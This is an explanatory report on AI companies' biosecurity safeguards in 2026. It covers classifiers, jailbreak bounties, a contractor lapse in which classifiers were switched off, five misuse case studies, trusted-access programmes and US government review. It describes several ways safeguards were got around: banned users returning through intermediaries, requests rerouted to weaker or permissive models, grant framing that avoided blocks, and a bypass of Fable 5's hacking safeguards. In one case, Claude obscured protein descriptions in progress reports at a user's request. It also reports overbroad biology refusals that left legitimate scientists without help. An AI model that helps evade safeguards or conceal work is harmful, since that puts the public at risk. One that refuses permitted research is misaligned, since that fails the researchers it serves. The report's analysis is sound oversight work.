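Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It asked PhD-level experts to plan a demanding virology task with the model's help, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures. An average of 1.8 or more was enough to rule out the dangerous level of ability. Outside specialists who questioned the model for two days found it useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but also found that it invented citations, flattered its users and struggled to tell promising ideas from implausible ones.

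Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 were a precaution, but the company's tone changed with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, including capabilities they could not find anywhere else. In September, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) describing the tests and safeguards for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons.

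Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different protections. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The company kept this arrangement for version 5.2, its latest, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI has applied the same cautious reasoning outside biology. In August it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

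### What each layer of protection is for

Both companies use several layers of protection, because they expect each one to fail sometimes.

Anthropic trains classifiers on a written set of rules about dangerous content to deny attackers sustained help. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question without making the model's answers worse. A trick that works once, or that makes the model less competent, should be much less useful. Anthropic concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, which would make the company less confident in its safeguards.

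Account monitoring is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. A slower program can examine a conversation more thoroughly afterward, and a company can suspend a user whose requests form a worrying pattern. OpenAI says it may ban such accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Anthropic planned this kind of delayed analysis as one of four main layers in October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026 it had made this work a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. It still investigates misuse and pays outside firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen account credentials.

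Both companies offer bug bounties, paying outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were taking part as of February 2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten prohibited biology and chemistry questions with a single jailbreak. Bounties improve security only if the companies fix the weaknesses found. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation between May 2025 and February 2026, but it took longer than it had hoped to fix those that researchers reported privately. It has since built an automated system to look for jailbreaks. In October 2026 it concluded that the system had met its goal of at least matching the combined efforts of bounty participants, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

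Weight security prevents a thief from running the model without these protections. Anthropic believes its security measures would stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state-backed groups. The company also removes some dangerous material from its training data, but someone who had the weights could probably undo much of this with further training, as with the open biology models.

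*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure to apply these safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company employs contractors through outside firms to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off the biology classifiers for all of these contractors, about 50,000 people. It also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Many of the outside firms did not screen their workers well enough to keep out even a low-skilled attacker.

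Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these systems. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate safety testing.

This seems to have been an accident, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the gap was still open when the company issued its February report, with its rating of "very low but not negligible". That report describes regular tests to confirm that the classifiers worked equally well on Anthropic's own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Evidently nobody ran an equivalent test on the contractors' systems. An outside auditor with a complete list of the ways to access the model might have found the problem much sooner.

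### What the protections cost

Classifiers require extra computing power because a second program has to read every conversation. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its first "constitutional" classifiers reported that they increased computing by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. In January 2026 the company described a redesigned version that increased computing by about 1 percent and refused one harmless request in 2,000.

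Most users never ask about biology, so although the protections seem to impose little burden on average, these figures don't show how much they affect the people who do. A refusal rate that is negligible for programmers could still make a model useless to a virologist.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards, which also covered other subjects such as cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But the model was largely unavailable to anyone working in biology. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

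In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted requests by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or help with a biology course. The classifier still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Scientists who need it for such work have to apply for trusted access.

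The broad block was also a change of approach. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, and doubted that the benefits of doing so would outweigh the harm to medical research. Four months later it blocked nearly everything, then relaxed the block in stages. Starting with a broad block is better if a company is unsure what a new model can do, provided that it does relax the block later. Commercial pressure should encourage it to do so, because drug companies are valuable customers.

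The developers pay for the classifiers, bounties and security staff, and users go without some answers. A rival that skips these safeguards therefore has lower costs and fewer irritated customers.

### How the companies rewrote their promises

This problem of rivals prompted the largest changes to the frameworks. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well below the relevant threshold or already had the safeguards the threshold required, regardless of what anyone else did.

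Anthropic ended that arrangement with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The policy now lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

This changes little for known weapons, because Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendations. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is much wider for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers.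 If a future Claude crosses this threshold, Anthropic could follow its plan, release the model and still fall short of what it believes the industry needs.

The policy also includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
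- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay its own models until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means that a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger either commitment to delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but this is a statement of intent.

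OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also has to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

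Anthropic defends its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company pauses while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that thresholds were harder to measure than it expected, that the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and that some of the protections it once envisaged may be impossible for one company to achieve. Meeting the strictest standard for securing model weights, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

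The argument is strongest for pausing, which could cause a company to lose its place at the frontier, and much weaker for ordinary safeguards. Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies then adopted similar classifiers. It also accepts that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen. The clauses therefore loosen a promise before the pressure that is supposed to justify the change exists.

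Smaller revisions have raised a related concern, because several came shortly before a model release or shortly after a missed deadline. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.

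Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and that a few corrupt employees mattered less to the threat it had in mind than a jailbreak that thousands of people could use. The new threshold for novel weapons is narrower in one way, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. It is broader in another, because it covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the February version required damage "far beyond" that.

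Still, an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find a way round it. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, since a rule that could never be relaxed would have to be weak from the start. But he wants them to need much better reasons than they do now, particularly when a release is approaching, and to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count. Otherwise the company decides when it is most tempted to relax the rule, which the if-then structure was supposed to prevent.

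Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far. The record in biology supports him. Both companies applied safeguards before they had to, and Anthropic blocked far more of Fable 5's biology than its policy required. This is a reason to trust the judgement of the people now in charge, but not to trust the written commitments, which would have permitted less cautious decisions.

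Outsiders have limited means of checking these safeguards. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. It requires an outside review of its risk reports only in some cases, such as when a model is "highly capable" or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, asks for one. The trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, which disclosed the gap in the contractors' safeguards.

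Violating Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be illegal. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses California's law on safety frameworks in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator would probably have to show that Anthropic had violated that framework, even if it had clearly departed from the better-known policy.

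## Anthropic's report on five biology cases, and access for verified scientists

Anthropic designed its biology safeguards largely around predictions of what a dangerous user would do. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, presents evidence of what some worrying users actually did. The report covers misuse ranging from espionage to fake dating apps, but its five biology case studies are the most unusual part. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

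The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. Some press coverage was less careful. The headline of Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded, while CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* at least kept the word "possible".

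### The five cases

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain and has no licensed treatment. The applicants wanted to study changes that affect how the virus spreads and escapes immunity, work that could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though it had already blocked the request.

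The investigators found an intermediary service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and its customers soon regained access. The service began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, using code that its developers had largely written with Claude. The classifier had worked on the original request, but Claude helped edit later documents from the chikungunya project.

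In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous strain that someone might misuse or release by accident. The plan was at a very early stage, although the data suggested the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

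The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic calls their help limited and "primarily clerical", which understates it, since they also helped with designing the study and deciding which experiments to prioritise. But the safeguards did keep the researcher from using the models that could have helped most.

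The third case involved orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. A customer of another intermediary used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The work was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. It aimed to find viral genes that disable an immune defence and to show that removing one of them weakens the virus. Knowing which genes disable the defence is equally useful to someone who wants to make a virus stronger. Because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, the classifiers did not block the request.

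The last two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. The atlas also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. International assessments had already raised concerns about work on such toxins in that location. The other researcher redesigned various toxins on a computer for a national research programme, mostly with therapeutic aims. This researcher told Claude to describe some of the proteins vaguely in the progress reports they wrote together.

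The classifiers let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic banned the accounts in May because the researchers were using Claude from regions it does not serve.

Anthropic banned these users for their location, so it did not have to prove anything about their biology work. This makes the bans easy to defend, but a scientist doing identical work in a supported country might have continued undisturbed.

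The five cases also differ from the threat that many experts emphasise. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI making this easier for less skilled people and states. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training, colleagues and institutional support. Claude mostly saved them time, which safeguards against novices do little to prevent.

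### Judging a stranger's research

Anthropic can see what a user types and some account information, but not the laboratory or what the user's employer plans to do with the results. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that such research at a military institution was concerning (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

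Even an honest scientist might not be able to say whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic therefore relies on warning signs, such as a military affiliation, a hidden location or deliberate vagueness, all of which can have innocent explanations. People may hide their location because Anthropic does not sell Claude there, and scientists are often vague about unpublished work. Some of these signs are also weak evidence. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

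Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries, because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It also says it is withholding the specific biological agents and techniques, but it does name chikungunya, so it presumably means finer details, such as particular strains. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means that other virologists cannot check whether the projects were as worrying as Anthropic thought, and the scientists cannot publicly dispute its account without identifying themselves.

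Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but among the biology cases, it specifically mentions doing so only for the first. Scientists therefore have little idea which conversations could be shared with a government, or which government.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to suspend or terminate a user's access if it suspects a violation. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which makes review more important. Anthropic mentions no independent review of the bans in its five case studies. An outside panel could examine the full evidence in confidence, much as IBBIS lets approved researchers see the restricted data from Microsoft's protein study. The panel could also hear from users who think Anthropic misjudged them.

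Two outside experts read the report before publication, and both supported its message. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, and the published evidence does not establish it. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported existing concerns about bad actors secretly using advanced AI. She warned that such people could "hide in plain sight" behind legitimate-looking research.

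Bettelheim and Owens report criticism aimed more at the wider system than at Anthropic's decisions. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Other experts prefer specialised tools such as AlphaFold to agents that can plan and act by themselves.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing cases that partly embarrass it, including one in which a banned operator returned within days. But it chose which cases and details to publish, and it describes the cases as illustrative. They are good evidence that scientists at state-linked institutions want to use American models and will break the rules to do so, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone uses those models to develop weapons.

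### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

Suppose that a million people use an AI model for biology and ten of them have harmful aims. A classifier correctly flags 95 percent of the harmful users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, but they show why even a classifier that seems very accurate would mostly flag innocent people:

| | Harmful aims | No harmful aims | Total |
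|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 on average | About 10,000 | About 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 on average | About 989,990 | About 989,990 |

Only about one flagged person in 1,050 (0.1 percent) has harmful aims. The classifier flags about 95 percent of dangerous people, but harmless users are so much more common that they make up nearly everyone it flags.

Even a better classifier would flag mostly harmless people. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless users, it would still flag about 1,000 of them, or more than 100 for each dangerous person. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

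Combining the classifier with other evidence works better. Suppose that 80 percent of the dangerous users hide their location, but only 2 percent of the wrongly flagged users do. If investigators looked only at flagged users with hidden locations, they would have about 200 innocent people and between seven and eight dangerous ones. About one in 27 would now be dangerous, a large improvement that supports Anthropic's argument that companies need information about accounts and institutions as well as the text of a request. But nearly all of these suspects would still be innocent, and the investigators would have missed about two dangerous users. The result would be worse if many harmless virologists worked in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

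Regular users can also be wrongly refused more often than a per-request error rate seems to suggest. Anthropic gives a rate of one wrongful refusal in 2,000 requests for its redesigned classifiers. At that rate, someone who sent 2,000 harmless requests would have about a 63 percent chance of being wrongly refused at least once, and a biologist's chance would probably be higher.

The harm from these errors depends on what the company does next. A wrongful block may delay a scientist by a few minutes, but a wrongful ban could interrupt a project, and a wrongful report to the police could damage a career. A classifier that is accurate enough for blocking may be far too inaccurate for bans or police reports. It makes sense to block on weak evidence, but a company should require much stronger evidence before it bans or reports someone.

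Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot both allow all the beneficial work and prevent all the harm, because the same technical request can serve either. In its view, the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access. The company withholds these capabilities by default and asks people who need them to show that they are legitimate, so it no longer has to find ten dangerous people among a million.

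The argument is convincing within limits, but the five cases don't test it because none involved a member of a trusted access programme. Several of the scientists seem to have worked at real institutions on plausible projects, which is much of what such a programme checks. Vetting would have excluded them mainly because of where they worked. It would be less effective against someone at an approved university with the same expertise and worse intentions.

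### What each company offers

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved organisations use Claude Mythos, the version of its best model with fewer restrictions on biology. Anthropic said in August that it was setting up access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, describes the programme as invite-only. In *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic now invites organisations to sign up and promises to notify those that may be eligible.

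Mythos still has some safeguards. TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest version as lacking the biology and cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable, the public version. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the previous Mythos as having its own safeguards, designed to support work in those fields. Approved scientists should therefore expect some refusals, though fewer than with Fable.

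OpenAI offers scientists two main routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations that want to use its ordinary models in biology. Scientists who need more can apply for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI launched it for business customers in the United States in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

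GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the most capable model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery has stricter monitoring than Research, and a Discovery customer needs a further review to move up. OpenAI thus vets Research customers more thoroughly but watches them less closely afterwards. This is convenient for scientists, but it makes a vetting mistake more serious.

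Google's arrangements for biology are less formal. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced in July that the company was giving "trusted researchers" access to its latest AI systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures. Google's safety framework treats this kind of access as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The safety of that access depends on whom Google trusts, and the company's announcement does not explain how it decides.

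Google has a formal access scheme for cybersecurity. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each organisation's background, including its security history and ethical record, and requires members to track which employees use the model. Fairwind is the only programme listed under trusted access in the contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Google could presumably adapt much of Fairwind for biology.

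| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route for biologists | Life Sciences Verification Program | Trusted Access for Biology Research, or GPT-Rosalind | Partnerships and selected access |
| Who can qualify | Approved life science organisations | Vetted organisations; US university laboratories have a separate GPT-Rosalind plan | Trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners |
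| What the company checks | The organisation and its intended use, with little public detail | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, governance and security | Not explained in the July announcement |
| What approval unlocks | Claude Mythos | Ordinary models for biology, or one of the two GPT-Rosalind tiers | Google DeepMind's latest AI systems |

OpenAI's terms are the most explicit. An applicant for OpenAI's ordinary models must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can then suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

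These are sensible protections against a dishonest employee, and they go further than many DNA providers' customer checks. But most of them depend on what the customer declares about itself. The terms let OpenAI ask for more documents but do not provide for outside inspection. If someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms, the customer must pay for certain third-party claims, which gives it a financial reason to supervise its staff.

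An applicant whom OpenAI rejects for GPT-Rosalind should follow the instructions in the decision notice, or contact customer support if the next step is unclear. IBBIS offers more to people who request Microsoft's restricted data, giving them an explanation and the right to challenge the decision.

### Selling to the people they vet

All three companies also have a commercial interest in biology. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, it named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the non-profit Allen Institute as customers. The technology site Neowin reported that Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk had begun using Claude for Life Sciences. Anthropic followed that product in June 2026 with a research application, which it describes in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026). Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AI to discover drugs.

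AI companies have a commercial incentive to fix bad refusals, since a model that cannot discuss proteins is hard to sell to a drug company. The same incentive could lead them to approve large customers too easily, because delaying a contract for careful review immediately costs them money.

Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it is developing drugs itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company's work has gone beyond computer evaluations. Anthropic decides who may use its strongest biology model and can see some of what those users are working on, and it may compete with them. Google has a similar conflict through Isomorphic Labs. There is no sign that either company has abused this position, but scientists would have more reason to trust the vetting if the people doing it had no role in drug development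 or sales and an outsider could confirm this.

### Refusals and privacy

The clearest public evidence that the safeguards frustrate scientists comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Anthropic's 85 percent cut in Fable 5's biology blocks is further evidence, since the aim was to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If people asked the same questions before and after the change, most of the requests Anthropic diverted in June were ones it would answer two months later.

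When a biology request to Fable is blocked, it goes to Opus 5, the weaker model that also drafted the orthopoxvirus application. A scientist whose request is blocked can therefore still get substantial help, and so can someone with worse intentions. The block hinders legitimate researchers less, and protects against misuse less, than it first appears to.

For drug companies, privacy may be a bigger obstacle than refusals. An unpublished drug target can be very valuable, and its owner may not want an AI company to keep a record of it. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data because it cannot investigate conversations it has not kept. *Claude Mythos*, from the product directory ustack.app, reports that customers of Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Anthropic later said it had taken steps in Fable 5.1 to address customers' feedback on data retention.

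OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default. But approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself give a customer zero data retention, and the enterprise privacy terms do not automatically cover academic laboratories on the special plan. A university scientist should read the terms before uploading anything confidential.

Anthropic's report may make some scientists more nervous. It observes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that could help governments understand and prepare for biological threats. This benefits security, but a harmless scientist with a valuable idea also discloses secrets to Claude, and would want to know who can read them. Keeping records for a fixed period, restricting which staff can open them, and logging each access would preserve most of the security benefit with much less harm to privacy.

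### Small and foreign laboratories

A large drug company already has lawyers, security staff and procedures for reporting misconduct, but a five-person laboratory may have none of these, even if its work is just as safe. The drug company can therefore meet OpenAI's requirements with little administrative work, while the small laboratory faces a serious obstacle. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories helps because it lets the lead scientist apply and includes free seats. But the plan is open only to universities in the United States and excludes API access, which researchers need to build the model into their own software.

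A laboratory elsewhere can apply only through an institution with a business agreement. Well-connected institutions can get access more easily. According to Google Cloud, for example, Google DeepMind announced accelerated access for all 17 US National Laboratories, starting with its AI co-scientist.

Anthropic has done more to subsidise small laboratories than to give them access to its best model. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists around the world. Applicants must lead research at an academic or non-profit institution, and can then add the members of their laboratory. Biologists and chemists on this plan can use only the Opus models for their work. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, and the programme's rules require a biosecurity assessment of each application.

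Projects funded by Anthropic's grants for rare disease research could be eligible for exemptions if they triggered the biology classifiers. Reviewing one project at a time suits a small laboratory, which can explain its experiment more easily than it can set up a compliance department. It also limits the damage from a reviewer's mistake, because the exemption need cover only that project.

Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have no legitimate route to any of this. Weber wants to go further and deny such capable models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Such a ban is defensible for the most dangerous capabilities, because a government with a secret weapons programme can easily give its scientists respectable jobs and documents. But if the 35 research efforts that Anthropic found are typical, the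 ban would mostly exclude people doing ordinary science. The chikungunya case suggests that the excluded scientists would turn to intermediaries or to other companies' models.

The companies could reduce the burden on legitimate laboratories by recognising each other's checks. A small laboratory may have to prove who it is to Anthropic, OpenAI and each of its DNA providers, all of which ask much the same questions. An independent body could verify the laboratory once and leave each company to decide what to allow. It could also offer a common appeal process and warn every company when a customer lost its approval. The companies would have to agree on how to protect customers' data, and a mistake by the shared body would affect all of them. But a laboratory with five people could realistically complete one application, and a company would have less reason to favour customers that have the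 resources to complete several.

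## US government review of frontier model releases in 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. That month the federal government forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, in which companies need the government's permission in practice although no law requires it. The White House denies that such a requirement exists.

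Concern about hacking, not biology, prompted these reviews. But the same models raise both concerns, and how officials handled hacking is the best guide so far to how they would handle a model that seemed dangerous in biology.

### From Project Glasswing to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The partners in this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

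Anthropic chose to restrict the model and picked the partners itself. The White House wanted a role in such decisions. In late May, it abruptly postponed an executive order nearly identical to the one President Trump later signed, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The postponed draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version with a 30-day period on 2 June.

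The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
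4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and a separate clause bars using the order as authority for mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because the government would have its own measure of when a model becomes dangerous.

That measure leaves out biology, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. General-purpose models tend to improve at both biology and hacking, so the strongest ones would probably be covered anyway, but a specialised biological design model would not be.

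### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

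The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

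If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But it also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left no time for discussion.

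On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, share threat reports with it before publication, report serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for government testing. The 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It does not elaborate, so the commitment on releases could mean anything from advance notice to a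 veto.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had already sent the Commerce Department 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that export law requires for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. The last of these matters most for companies because, if officials did not ask, cooperating with them offered Anthropic little protection.

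### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

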